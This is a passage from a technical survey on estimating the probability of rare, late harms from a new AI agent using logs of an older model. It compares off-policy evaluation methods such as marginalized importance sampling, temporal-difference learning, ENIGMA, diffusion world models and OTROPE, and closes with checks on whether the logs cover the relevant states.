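Xie and colleagues prove a limit for episodes with a fixed number of steps H, using a separate distribution over states for each step. In general, the mean squared error is at most of order H³/m. If the total reward in an episode has a fixed maximum, as it does when the only reward is 1 for harm, this improves to H/m. The main part of the limit is

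(1/m) × sum over steps t and states s of [ d_π,t(s)² / d_b,t(s) ] × variance of ρ_t × (r_t + V_{t+1}),

where d_t(s) is the probability of being in state s at step t, ρ_t is the action ratio, and V_{t+1} is the new model's remaining probability of harm.

This expression suits rare outcomes better than MWLA's theorem does, because V is small when harm is unlikely. In the example, r + V never exceeds 1, so its square is never larger than r + V. With a largest action ratio of 3, a largest state ratio of 9 and 50 steps, the main part is at most 3 × 9 × 50 × v / m, where v is the probability of harm within 50 steps. The corresponding relative error shrinks as 1/√(m v), as it does when counting harmful episodes.

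The theorem applies only if there are enough logs to include visits to the least likely state at each step. The old model is in stage three at step three in only one episode in 10,000, and the new model in nine. For 50 steps, the theorem requires about 6 million logs. The main part of the error limit is then about 13% in relative terms, and the remaining terms roughly double it. If we replaced V with its largest possible value of 1, the limit would be 1.5 percentage points, more than the outcome probability.

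Xie and colleagues also compare their result with the Cramér-Rao bound, a lower limit on an estimator's variance. Their method's variance is within a factor of H of this bound. The gap comes from the old model's random choice of actions, which the method reweights with known probabilities. This randomness is also why using known action probabilities raised the relative standard error in the example from 2.7% to 11.4%. Xie and colleagues conjecture that no method can close the gap when the possible actions far outnumber the logs, as they would if each action were a whole message.

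In one of Xie and colleagues' simulations, the agent enters a state it can never leave if its action, a number between 0 and 1, falls within a narrow window. With 64 steps, their method's error fell in proportion to 1/√m from the start, where m is the number of episodes. Product importance sampling had not reached that rate with 4,096 episodes. The stationary method of Liu and colleagues did not improve with more episodes, because in the long run the agent is always in the state it cannot leave. With 1,024 episodes, the relative error of Xie and colleagues' method grew in proportion to √H, where H is the number of steps. However, the target policy enters the permanent state by the halfway point in about 60% of episodes, so this outcome isn't rare either.

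The analysis of Yin and colleagues is closer to the example because it allows episodes of any length, though it assumes that every log runs to its true end. With high probability, the main part of the error is at most

4 × sum over pairs of d_π(s, a) × √( 2 × variance(s, a) × ln term / (m × d_b(s, a)) ).

The variance here is the variance of the cost of one step from the pair plus the value remaining after that step. The logarithmic term depends on the number of pairs and the confidence level. If we take it to be ln(6/0.05), or 4.8, the formula gives a relative error of 45% for 100,000 complete logs.

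The conditions for this result are very demanding because they depend on the occupancy of the rarest pair in the logs, which in the example is the stage-three shortcut, at 0.000772. One condition requires more than 120 million logs. Another depends on the square of the longest logged episode's length divided by the square of that occupancy. With an unspecified constant set to 1, it would require about 80 billion logs even if the longest episode had only 100 steps.

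Yin and colleagues conjecture that the best achievable error follows a similar formula, but without the factor of 4 or the logarithmic term, and with each pair's contribution squared before they are added. With a constant of 1, this formula gives 2.7% in the example, which equals the relative standard error of the tabular estimate from complete logs. The proven limit in this example is about 16 times larger than the actual error, and most of the difference comes from the proof rather than the data.

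### Predicting rare events from short trajectories

Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, prove that under certain conditions, trajectories much shorter than the time a rare event takes to occur can be enough to predict it accurately, as measured by relative error. Their setting is on-policy, which means that the data come from the same process whose outcomes they want to predict.

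The process moves among n states until it leaves a chosen set. The goal is to estimate u(i), the expected total reward from state i until it leaves. If the only reward is 1 for leaving through a particular state, u(i) is the probability of that outcome. The data are M short trajectories of at most τ steps each.

To join the trajectories, Cheng and Weare use least-squares temporal difference learning. It works as follows:

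1. For each starting state, calculate how often the trajectories end in each other state and how much reward they collect.
2. Write one equation per starting state: its value equals the average reward collected plus the average value of the states where its trajectories end.
3. Solve all the equations together, with the values outside the set fixed at their known rewards.

With τ = 1, the method is much like the tabular flow equation, and no single trajectory has to run from the starting state of interest to the outcome.

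The alternative, which the paper calls Monte Carlo, averages over complete trajectories that begin in state i. If u(i) is a small probability, the number of trajectories needed grows as 1/u(i), as it does when counting harmful episodes. Each trajectory must also continue until the process leaves the set, which may take a very long time.

Cheng and Weare show that sampling errors in the transition frequencies don't behave like the worst case in standard numerical analysis. In that worst case, solving the equations magnifies errors by a factor that grows with the average time to leave the set, divided by τ, which suggests that short trajectories should not help. But the variance of an estimated transition frequency is roughly proportional to the transition's probability, so unlikely transitions also have small absolute errors.

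They use the delta method to derive the variance in large samples. This method treats the estimate as approximately linear in each measured frequency, so it multiplies the error in a frequency by the rate at which the estimate changes with it. For τ = 1, the variance is

(1/M) × sum over states k of (expected visits to k)² × (variance of the value after one step from k) / (share of trajectories that start in k).

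Under further conditions, the relative variance is at most a constant times n³/M. The amount of data needed for a given relative accuracy therefore grows no faster than the cube of the number of states, even if u(i) shrinks exponentially.

The experiments use a row of n states, in which the process can stay put or move to a neighbour at each step. It spends most of its time near the two ends and in the middle, and rarely crosses the regions between them. Cheng and Weare estimate the average time to reach either end and the probability of reaching the right end before the left. Each data set contains 10n³ single steps, with starting states drawn evenly from all states except the two ends. The paper's formulas give the following true values.

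| States, n | Single steps in the data | Chance of reaching the right end first, from next to the left end | Average steps to either end, from the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80,000 | 0.83% | 500 |
| 40 | 640,000 | 0.024% | 21,000 |
| 80 | 5,120,000 | 0.000028% | 24 million |

With 80 states, the whole data set has fewer steps than one average trajectory starting from the middle state. Even so, the large-sample formula gives a relative standard error of about 6% for the probability of 0.000028%. Monte Carlo would need about 900 million complete trajectories from the middle state to match that error. Cheng and Weare generated 30,000 independent data sets of each size, and the measured errors agreed well with the formula. Relative to the true values, the mean squared error per trajectory grew more slowly than n³ for both quantities, while Monte Carlo's grew exponentially.

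Longer trajectories sometimes work better than single steps. In a version with 40 states where the process moved only a fifth as often, the error was smallest for trajectories of about 30 steps. The process stays in the same state in most very short trajectories, and with very long ones the method approaches Monte Carlo and loses its advantage.

The n³ result has three main conditions. Every state's share of the starts must be at least a fixed fraction of 1/n. The process must be able to get from any state in the set to any other through transitions whose probabilities stay above a fixed minimum as n grows. Jumps between distant states must be very unlikely. The three-stage example fails the second condition because the agent never returns to an earlier stage. The estimate can still be accurate in that example, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

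The condition on starting states matters especially for logs. Cheng and Weare repeated the experiments with starts drawn in proportion to how often the process visits each state in the long run. The relative variance then grew exponentially with n. With 80 states and the same 5.12 million steps, the estimate usually did not exist, because the data contained no starts from some of the states between the peaks. A developer's logs are more like this second experiment, because they contain each state only as often as the old model reached it, and the states just before a rare harm are usually rare too.

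### The error in the three-stage example

The same delta method gives the error of the flow-equation estimate from 100,000 old-model logs cut at 20 steps. The effect of a shortcut is certain and the new model's action probabilities are known, so the only uncertain inputs are the stay probabilities for the three stages. A stay probability is the chance that a normal step leaves the task running, and its true value is 0.9 in each stage.

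Let c be this chance for one stage. The new model passes the stage with probability

p = 0.03 / (1 − 0.97c).

At c = 0.9, increasing c by 0.001 raises p by about 0.76% of its value, so the relative error in p is about 7.64 times the error in c. With N recorded normal steps in the stage, the standard error of c is √(0.9 × 0.1 / N), or 0.3/√N. The stage therefore contributes a relative standard error of 7.64 × 0.3 / √N, or about 2.29/√N.

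| Stage | Recorded normal steps | Contribution to relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One | 818,000 | 0.25% |
| Two | 54,800 | 0.98% |
| Three | 2,860 | 4.28% |
| All three combined | 875,660 | 4.4% |

The outcome probability is the product of the three values of p, so to get the total error we add the squared contributions and take the square root. The result is 4.4%, much lower than the 11.8% for product importance sampling with complete logs. Stage three accounts for about 95% of the variance but provides only 0.3% of the normal steps, so more logs that ended in stage one would hardly improve the estimate.

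This small table makes the method look better than it would in practice. The logs provide almost 900,000 steps to estimate three numbers, and the evaluator knows which stage the agent is in at every step. A real agent could reach a dangerous point in many ways. Suppose stage three came in 100 equally common versions, each with its own row in the table, and the agent stayed in one version until it left the stage. The 29 recorded stage-three shortcuts would be spread across 100 rows, and about 75 rows would have none. If the estimator treated shortcuts in those rows as harmless, its estimate would average about 0.33%, which is 75% too low. The delta method would not detect this because it measures only the uncertainty in transitions that the logs contain.

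More stages would cause a similar difficulty. With six stages instead of three, the new model would cause harm in 0.017% of episodes. There would be a 94% chance that 100,000 complete old-model logs contained no harm, in which case the estimate would be zero. But if the developer could start the agent in each stage equally often, 60,000 single steps would give a relative standard error of about 5.6%. The difference comes entirely from where the data start, because ordinary logs all start in stage one.

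### An estimator trained on synthetic problems

When logs are scarce, an estimator can also use information from other problems. Yu, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, train a neural network called InCOPE on many artificial evaluation problems whose true answers are known. For a new problem, the network predicts the expected return from the target policy and a summary of the logs, which includes visit counts, rewards and estimated transition frequencies for each state-action pair. The method is "in-context" because the network uses the new problem's data only as input, without further training.

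Yu and colleagues test InCOPE on grid navigation, tumour treatment, vehicle dispatch and a semi-synthetic model of sepsis care with 25 treatment combinations. For each area, they use 3,000 artificial problems for training and another 600 to select the final network. They train one network per area and a single network for all four, and repeat the training five times. They compare InCOPE with six classical estimators, including self-normalised per-decision importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and a tabular form of marginalized importance sampling. They report that InCOPE is more accurate than these estimators when there are few logs and the two policies differ substantially.

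This result has limited relevance to rare, late harms. InCOPE works with small tables and a known number of steps, but the outcome probability concerns episodes with no fixed length. Training minimises the squared error, scaled by the typical spread of values in each area, so a large relative error on a very small probability adds little to the loss.

Yu and colleagues also prove that the ideal network predicts the average true value among training problems that could have produced the same summary of the logs. Suppose the logs show no harm and fit two training problems equally well, one with an outcome probability of 0.1% and the other with 2%. The ideal prediction is 1.05%, more than ten times too high for the first problem and about half the true value for the second. This estimate may still be better than the zero that a classical estimator would give. But it then depends mainly on which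 artificial problems the researchers chose for training, and its accuracy on a new AI model depends on how well those problems represent that model's behaviour.

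## What should count as a state in a conversation or an agent run?

In the three-stage example, the evaluator knows the agent's stage at every step, and what happens next depends only on that stage. Transcripts of conversations and agent runs have no such label, so the evaluator has to decide which parts of a transcript make up the state. Occupancy ratios lose their advantage if the state includes the whole transcript, but leaving out too much biases the estimate.

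### The whole transcript as the state

The safest choice seems to be the entire transcript so far, because the state then omits nothing that the logs contain. But only one sequence of messages leads to any given transcript, so the occupancy of a pair is the probability of that one sequence:

d_π(s_t, a_t) = μ(s_1) × π(a_1|s_1) × P(s_2|s_1, a_1) × … × P(s_t|s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) × π(a_t|s_t)

d_b(s_t, a_t) = μ(s_1) × b(a_1|s_1) × P(s_2|s_1, a_1) × … × P(s_t|s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) × b(a_t|s_t)

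w(s_t, a_t) = d_π(s_t, a_t) / d_b(s_t, a_t) = ρ_1 × … × ρ_t

When each state is the whole history, marginalized importance sampling reduces to the per-decision method, because the probabilities of the user's messages cancel and leave the product of action ratios. Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021) derive the same kind of path product for the occupancies of a dialogue system in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*.

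These products are extreme even in short agent runs. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* reports that, on four tasks with runs of at most 30 steps, they spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude when the new agent took a random action half the time.

Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, express the cost of losing the Markov property as a formula for the lowest variance that a well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples. For episodes with a fixed number of steps, the main part of this limit is

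without the Markov property: (1/m) × sum over t of the average of (ρ_1 × … × ρ_t)² × variance of r_t + V_{t+1} given the history and a_t

with the Markov property: (1/m) × sum over t of the average of w_t(s_t, a_t)² × variance of r_t + V_{t+1} given s_t and a_t

where m is the number of logs and w_t is the ratio of the two models' probabilities of being at that pair on step t. Both limits also include the variance of V over starting states. The only difference is the weight, which is the product of action ratios in the first limit and its average, w_t, in the second. In the earlier process without stages, the average squared product at step 500 is about 4 × 10⁸, while the average squared w_t is 1.04. If the state is the transcript, the two limits are identical.

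Methods that don't use the old model's action probabilities can do even worse. Suppose every logged transcript is unique from the first prompt onwards, which is realistic for free text. Each state-action pair then occurs once, and the tabular flow equation of MWLA gives the weight

π(a_1|s_1) × … × π(a_t|s_t).

This product is not divided by the old model's probabilities, because in the logs the old model appears to have sent each message with certainty. A 200-token message whose tokens each have a probability of one half has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, so the estimate is practically zero whatever the logs contain. MSWLA, the variant that uses known action probabilities, gives the product of action ratios instead.

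Using the transcript as the state also prevents the flow equation from correcting for truncation. If logs stop at step 20, they contain no actions from later transcripts, so coverage fails. The logs can support only an estimate of harm within 20 steps.

### States that merge histories

The solution is to use a shorter state that many histories share. It could be a list of facts extracted from the transcript, the current screen, or a vector of numbers calculated by a neural network. Reinforcement learning researchers call this state abstraction.

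The occupancy ratio of a merged state-action pair is the average of its members' ratios, weighted by how often the old model visits each. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared ratio, so merged ratios can have lower variance, as Pavse and Hanna (2022) prove in *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction*. They also give conditions under which an evaluator can estimate the merged ratios from data.

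If histories merged under the same summary always have the same average reward for the same action, the true merged ratios still give the true return. Estimating those ratios requires further conditions. The flow equation remains exact if the merged histories also have the same probabilities for the next summary and the same action probabilities under the new model.

A language model reads the whole transcript, so it is hard to ensure that histories with the same summary lead to the same action probabilities. An agent's next command may depend on a remark from 30 messages earlier, even if the website or database it uses responds only to the current command. An evaluator can run the new model on old transcripts and average its action probabilities within each summary, but that average reflects the histories that the old model produced. The new model might reach the same summary through different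 histories.

One logged run from the world-model paper shows what a summary can drop. The agent spent 16 steps shopping on WebShop, a simulated online store, for cruelty-free makeup palettes under $40. Early on, it searched for a literal placeholder instead of a product, went back, and later issued the same query twice. An evaluator could forget most of this, because the store's response to a query doesn't depend on earlier failed attempts. The task and the current page would cover nearly everything except the option selected on the final product page, where the agent chose set-a, switched to set-b, and then bought the product.

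Suppose set-a had been the wrong product, and the state recorded the page but not the selected option. If the old model selected set-a in 10% of its purchases from that page and the new model in 50%, then 10% of the logged purchases from that page would be wrong. Applying that rate to the new model would give an estimate one fifth of the true rate. More logs would not correct this. If both models had selected set-a equally often, leaving out the option would not have biased the estimate. An omitted detail causes bias when it affects later outcomes and its frequency within the same recorded state differs between the two models.

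Leaving out a detail the model did not choose, such as a task's difficulty, can also bias the estimate. In the three-stage example, suppose half of all tasks are hard and half are easy, and a normal step ends a hard task with probability 0.05 and an easy one with probability 0.15. The new model's true outcome probability is then 3.04%. If the state records the stage but not the difficulty, the estimate from unlimited old-model logs is 3.41%. The old model takes fewer shortcuts, so hard tasks, whose runs are more likely to last until stage three, make up a larger share of its stage-three steps than of the new model's.

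Evaluators can merge actions as well as states. Many different texts may have the same effect, and a ratio for the effect has less variance than a ratio for the wording. But the probability of an effect is hard to calculate. In a logged run on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the model wrote "go to garbagecan 1." with a full stop, while it was already at the garbage can. The software that collected the logs could not match this to a permitted command and executed "go to cabinet 1" instead. The correct action ratio for that step would add up the probabilities of all the texts that the software turns into "go to cabinet 1", and nobody can list them all. The paper's importance-sampling baselines instead use the probability of the executed command's own text.

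### Occupancy ratios for dialogues

ENIGMA, a method from Jiang and colleagues, applies occupancy ratios to conversations between people and dialogue systems. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the system's reply, and the reward is a human rating between 0 and 1 that arrives only at the end.

ENIGMA belongs to the DICE family, and its estimator requires a process that never ends. The method therefore pads each conversation to a common length T_max with artificial states with zero reward, then links the last padding state to the start of a new conversation. The expected rating is the average reward per step multiplied by T_max.

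The padding is necessary because conversations differ in length. Suppose 80% of the new system's conversations get a rating of 1 and the rest get 0, so the expected rating is 0.8. Without padding, the average reward per turn is 0.1 if successful conversations last 5 turns and failed ones last 20, but 0.16 if both last 5. Converting either figure back to 0.8 requires the new system's average conversation length, which the developer does not know.

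MWLA handles episodes of different lengths directly, so it needs neither padding nor a maximum length. In the three-stage example, a maximum length of T_max = 100 would be enough for nearly every episode, but about 90% of the steps would be padding.

To find the ratios ζ(s, a), ENIGMA solves a max-min problem. It chooses ζ ≥ 0 to maximise, and the functions ν and λ to minimise,

average of ζ(s, a) × [ ν(s′, a′) − ν(s, a) ] + λ × [ average of ζ(s, a) − 1 ] − α × average of ζ(s, a)².

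The averages run over the logged and padded steps. a′ is a reply that the new system generates to the logged conversation at s′, so the developer must be able to query the new system but doesn't need users to talk to it. The function ν has the same role as the test function q in MWLA: if the ratios are correct, the bracket averages to zero for every ν. The number λ penalises ratios whose average is not 1. The last term, with α = 1 in the experiments, discourages large ratios. If ν could take any form, the balance condition alone would determine ζ, and this last penalty would change nothing. With a limited network and few logs, the penalty favours the most even weights among those that roughly balance.

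Training only approximately enforces the average of 1, so Jiang and colleagues add a step that they call post-normalisation. Let ζ_i be the ratio at the last turn of conversation i and r_i its rating. The final estimate is

(sum of ζ_i × r_i) / (sum of ζ_i).

This is a self-normalised estimator like the one for product weights.

ENIGMA's states are whole conversations, so its exact ratios are products of action ratios. The method can still work because it never calculates those products. It represents ζ and ν with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, plus two small output networks. Such a network tends to give similar conversations similar ratios, so the encoder merges histories without anyone specifying which ones. The paper does not show that this is why the method works, but the explanation fits one of its tests, in which estimates became less stable and less accurate without the pretrained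 encoder.

### ENIGMA's experiments

In the AirDialog experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained 24 sales agents for flight bookings on different portions of a set of 402,038 human conversations. Twenty people then each talked to every agent five times and scored the conversations, 100 per agent. ENIGMA evaluated each agent using only the conversations of the other 23.

The ConvAI2 experiment used 29 existing agents for casual conversation, with human ratings on ten measures of language quality. The paper gives the number of logged conversations as 2,616 in one place and 3,316 in another. Here too, the method left out the logs of the agent being evaluated.

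The main alternative was self-play. For AirDialog, the researchers trained a simulated customer to talk to each agent. For ConvAI2, two copies of the same agent talked to each other, and a separate model predicted the rating. The table gives the Pearson correlation between estimated and human scores, averaged over the different ratings. This correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line.

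| Test | ENIGMA | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| AirDialog, all agents | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| AirDialog, better agents only | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| ConvAI2, all logs | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| ConvAI2, a random 10% of logs | 0.73 | – |
| ConvAI2, without logs from similar agents | 0.65 | 0.36 |

On AirDialog, two standard measures of language quality, BLEU and perplexity, barely correlated with task success. In a closer test of two agents, estimates approached the true scores only with post-normalisation. The estimates from a method that fitted only a Q function stayed at zero.

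The last row of the table is the most relevant to a new AI model. Without logs from agents similar to the one being evaluated, the correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.65. Jiang and colleagues had collected logs from similar agents because they expected no method to work when the ratios are large. A new model may differ from its predecessor much more than one of these agents differed from the next.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that the estimates are close to the true values. If every estimate were half the true value, the correlation would still be perfect. Such estimates are good enough for choosing the best of 24 agents, but a developer who wants the probability of an outcome needs an estimate close to the true value.

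ENIGMA has no procedure for conversations that end early. Its algorithm requires a rating for every log, but the rating comes only at the end of a conversation. Dropping the unrated conversations or rating them zero would cause the truncation bias described earlier. The balance term doesn't use ratings, so steps from these conversations could in principle still help estimate the ratios. The experiments don't test this, and they don't include a rare outcome.

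### Simulating the environment

Instead of weighting old runs, an evaluator can learn a model of the environment and let the new agent act in it. This is the approach of *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, whose method is called ADWM. It works as follows:

1. A network compresses each observation, such as a web page, into a vector of 64 numbers, and a second network summarises the sequence of vectors and actions so far.
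2. The new agent receives the current vector, translated into a form that it can read, and chooses an action.
3. A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing random noise, produces the vector for the next observation.
4. Other networks predict the reward and whether the run has ended, and the process repeats until it has.

The simulation estimates the new agent's score without importance weights. Its state is the learned summary, so a detail that the networks fail to encode cannot affect the simulated future. The researchers trained their own text encoder because, they warn, an ordinary one can give similar vectors to two observations that differ only in a negation but lead to different results. When they halved the vector to 32 numbers, the estimates ranked the agents in exactly the reverse order on WebShop, but not on two other tasks.

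Guidance also pushes the diffusion model towards observations after which the new agent's likely actions resemble those in the logs. The paper states that, with a perfect model of the logs and guidance at full strength, the simulated runs would follow the new agent's true distribution. This is not generally correct, because the derivation drops the old agent's action probabilities when calculating the normalising constant. In a real environment, the next observation depends on the history and the action, not on what the agent is likely to do afterwards.

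In the three-stage example, exact guidance would raise the chance that a normal step ends the task from 10% to about 13.5%, because a finished run has no more actions that could be unlikely. If the new model then chose its own actions in this altered environment, the estimate would be 0.64% instead of 1.318%. ADWM's guidance is weaker and looks only five steps ahead, so these figures don't measure its actual error.

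The experiments used HotpotQA (questions that require several searches), ScienceWorld (simulated science tasks), ALFWorld and WebShop. The researchers trained each world model on 256 to 744 logged runs. To obtain agents of different quality, they replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a new agent's actions with random ones. They then ran each version in the real environment to find its true score.

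ADWM ranked these versions fairly well. The rank correlation between estimated and true scores averaged 0.82 over six comparisons and was never below 0.67. Self-normalised product weighting averaged 0.48 and fitted Q-evaluation 0.10. However, five of the six comparisons had only five versions to rank, and the estimates were averages over five random seeds. With single seeds, the mean correlation was 0.34 and 0.38 in the two ALFWorld comparisons and 0.54 on WebShop.

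The estimated scores themselves were far from the true ones. These results are for one ALFWorld agent, and each true score is based on 72 real runs.

| Random actions | True success rate | ADWM's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.3% | 55.4% |
| 25% | 9.7% | 54.7% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 53.7% |
| 75% | 0% | 53.8% |
| 100% | 0% | 54.1% |

An agent that never succeeded in 72 runs received an estimated success rate of 54%. The method pushes estimates upwards because training counted each successful run five times, to compensate for their scarcity, and because a simulated run's score is the highest reward predicted at any step. The paper presents ADWM as a method for ranking and acknowledges that rank correlation does not measure whether absolute values are accurate. Its estimates could not be used as probabilities if the outcome were a harm.

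Runs were limited to 12 or 30 steps, which is short by the standards of current agents. The 256 ALFWorld runs behind the table averaged 29.5 steps, so most must have ended at the 30-step limit. Simulated runs also stopped after at most 30 steps, so the experiments do not show whether the world model could predict what happens after a log is cut off. The experiments also did not target a rare outcome, although only about nine of these ALFWorld runs succeeded.

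### Matching responses by meaning

*OTROPE* takes a different route for single responses. The developer has human ratings for some of the old model's responses and none for the new model's. The developer also has a cheap but unreliable judge, such as a group of small language models, that can rate any response. The estimate is

average judge rating of the new model's responses + sum over old responses of w_i × (human rating − judge rating).

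The second part corrects the judge's errors, using weights meant to make the old responses resemble the new ones. To calculate the weights, OTROPE converts each prompt and response into a vector that represents its meaning, then uses optimal transport to find how to move one distribution of vectors onto the other over the shortest total distance. This method doesn't need the probabilities of the texts, which are unavailable for many commercial models.

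The weights can take any non-negative values that add up to 1, so the total distance is smallest when each new response is matched to the nearest old one. The weight w_i is then the share of new responses whose nearest neighbour is old response i. In effect, the method corrects the judge's rating of each new response by the judge's error on the most similar old response. The implementation smooths this matching over several neighbours.

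The matching gives the right answer in large samples if the old responses cover the same region of meaning as the new ones and the judge's error changes gradually within that region. Rare harms can violate the second condition, because two commands that differ by one flag or file path may lie close together even though only one destroys data. If the judge misses the dangerous command and the nearest old response is harmless, the correction is zero.

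The method can also need many human ratings. Part of its error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of ratings and d is roughly the number of independent directions in which responses vary. With d = 10, halving that part takes about 1,000 times as many ratings.

In the experiments, the outcome was the share of comparisons in which people preferred the model's response to a competitor's. The data came from two collections of human preferences, RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena. Across four target policies and two ways of combining the small judges, OTROPE had the lowest mean absolute error in every case, ranging from 1.0 to 10.3 percentage points. A much larger judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, had errors of 15.3 to 22.8 points when used alone. For one target policy with 1,600 ratings, the errors were about 26 to 30 points with the judges alone, about 26 with the matching alone,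 and about 7 with both.

An error of one percentage point is small for a win rate near 50%, but it is three quarters of the new model's outcome probability in the three-stage example. The experiments include no rare outcomes, and because each test concerns a single response, they include no long runs or logs that end early. The paper leaves multi-turn interactions to future work. Extending the method to them is difficult because it needs fresh responses from the new model. A developer can generate that model's next reply to a stored conversation, but can't observe how the real user would have reacted to it.

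### When users choose the model

All of these methods assume that the old and new models face the same environment. That assumption can fail if users choose which model to use. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of coding assistants, where the difficulty of a software project may influence both which assistant the developer picks and whether its code works. This common cause, called a confounder, makes a direct comparison of the assistants misleading. Even the entire transcript may not record the project's difficulty.

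In the three-stage example with hard and easy tasks, suppose half of all tasks are hard, but users mostly give the old model easy ones, so only 10% of its logs come from hard tasks. The new model will face the full mixture, and its true outcome probability is 3.04%. If the logs don't record difficulty, the flow equation gives 1.21%. If they do, but the developer uses the logs' share of hard tasks, it gives 1.01%. The developer must also replace the starting probabilities μ with those of the population that will use the new model.

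Jin and Syrgkanis propose combining the logs with two other sources when the common cause is unrecorded. One is a small randomised experiment, in which chance rather than the user determines the model. The other is a simulator that reruns a model on stored inputs. They prove that these two sources are sufficient without the logs:

value of model a for input x = average of r*(x, output), over the outputs that the simulator generates for a and x,

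where r*(x, output) is the average outcome in the experiment for that input and output. The simulator shows what each model would produce, and the experiment shows how people's results depend on it. The ordinary logs can then reduce the random error, but they contribute nothing to the validity of the comparison.

The conditions are hard to meet for a developer who wants to assess a harm before release. The result covers only models that took part in the experiment, so some users would have to receive the new model. The outputs in the experiment must also cover everything that the simulator can generate. The theorem applies only to a single round of generation. In a longer conversation, the user's unrecorded goals influence each message and therefore the model's later outputs, and Jin and Syrgkanis state that their assumption then generally fails.

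The researchers tested six ways of using the three sources on cached summaries and software patches. The outputs were real, but the researchers created the confounding by choosing how simulated users picked models. In the summary task, they measured regret, how far the recommended model's score fell below the best available score on a scale from 0 to 1. With 2,000 ordinary logs and 20 randomised labels, a method that used only the experiment had a regret of 0.0170, compared with 0.0128 for a method that pooled the experiment with the logs. With 200 randomised labels, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128.

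Using the confounded logs alone also gave a regret of 0.0128, so in this task the confounding hardly affected which model looked best. Estimates of each model's average score were less reliable. With 20,000 logs and 100 to 800 randomised labels, the typical error of the direct estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.08, depending on the method. On a probability scale, that would be 2 to 8 percentage points, which is larger than the outcome probability of 1.318% in the original example.

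## How can one tell whether the logs can support the estimate?

Every estimator described so far produces a number from any set of logs, even logs with almost no evidence about the harm, so a developer should examine the logs before relying on the estimate. The simplest checks require only counting, while later ones require assumptions, expert labels or new trials.

### Counting steps in the late states

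The developer first counts how often logged episodes reach the states that can lead to the harm. These are the expected counts for 100,000 old-model episodes of the three-stage example:

| | Complete logs | Logs cut at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Logs with a step in stage three | 842 | 529 |
| Normal steps in stage three | 7,640 | 2,860 |
| Shortcuts in stage three (harms) | 77 | 29 |

The number of separate logs and the number of steps both matter. Steps from the same log may share a cause that the state omits, such as a difficult task, so 2,860 steps from 529 logs can contain less information than 2,860 independent steps.

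The developer should also run the new model on stored contexts from the late states and compare its choices with the logged actions. If the new model often picks an action that the logs rarely contain, there is a gap in coverage. This comparison cannot find states that only the new model would reach, because the logs contain no contexts from them.

Logs with no harmful episodes put an upper limit on the new model's risk only if the weights have a known upper limit. If 100,000 complete logs contained no harm, the old model's outcome probability would be below about 0.003% with 95% confidence. In the example, no harmful episode can have a product weight above 27, so the new model's outcome probability would be below about 27 times that, or 0.08%.

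### Effective sample size and the largest weights

The effective sample size summarises how unevenly the weights are spread:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²).

The effective sample size equals the number of logs if all weights are equal, and 1 if a single log has all the weight. For product weights on 100,000 complete logs of the example, it is about 64,000, but most of the weight belongs to harmless episodes. Using only the harmful logs' weights gives an effective sample size of 72, and 1/√72 is the relative standard error of 11.8% found earlier. For a rare outcome, the figure to report is the one computed from the harmful logs.

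The largest weights show whether a few logs determine the result. In the example, the harmful logs have an expected total weight of 1,318, and no single log can contribute more than 27, or about 2%. In the earlier 500-step process, a few logs dominate, and the effective sample size can understate the problem. The true average squared weight there is about 4 × 10⁸, so 100,000 logs provide far less information than one run of the new model. But the formula for effective sample size never gives a value below 1, and the most extreme weights are usually missing from the sample. An average weight well below 1 is a sign that they are missing.

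A high effective sample size does not guarantee coverage either. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used one language model's responses to 4,961 prompts to evaluate four other configurations. One was a clone of the original with a different random seed. Its weights should all have been 1, but its effective sample size was only 26% of the number of logs, partly because the recomputed token probabilities were unreliable. For the other three configurations, which did differ from the original, it was below 1%. Smoothing made the weights more equal and raised these three figures to between 82% and 95%, but it could not add responses of the kind that the new configurations write. With the smoothed weights, the estimates put pairs of configurations in the right order only 47% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

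Landesberg and Narayan therefore also measure coverage directly. They compute the average log-probability per token that the new model assigns to each of its own responses, and set a threshold that 90% of those responses meet. Coverage is the share of logged responses that also meet the threshold. It was 80% for the clone and 19% to 49% for the other three. They advise against relying on reweighted logs when coverage is below 70%.

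The reason is a lower limit on the standard error. Suppose a region contains a share α of the new model's responses and a share β of the logged ones. If σ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome for any given response in that region, the standard error with n logs is at least

σ × α / √(β × n).

With α = 90% and β = 1%, this is nine times σ/√n, so offsetting it would take 81 times as many logs. Even a high coverage score is weak evidence that the logs can support an estimate of a rare harm, because the score is based on the new model's typical responses, and the harmful ones may all be among the 10% it leaves out.

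### The mismatch between occupancies

Marginalized importance sampling weights single steps, so its corresponding check compares occupancies. Li, Bi and Ding use the measure

Ψ = sum over pairs of d_π(s, a)² / q(s, a),

where q is the occupancy in the data and both occupancies are rescaled to add up to 1. Ψ equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is 1 if the data match the new model's occupancy exactly, and it has no upper limit as coverage of any pair disappears. If the estimated occupancies are accurate enough, the mean squared error is at most a constant times Ψ/n.

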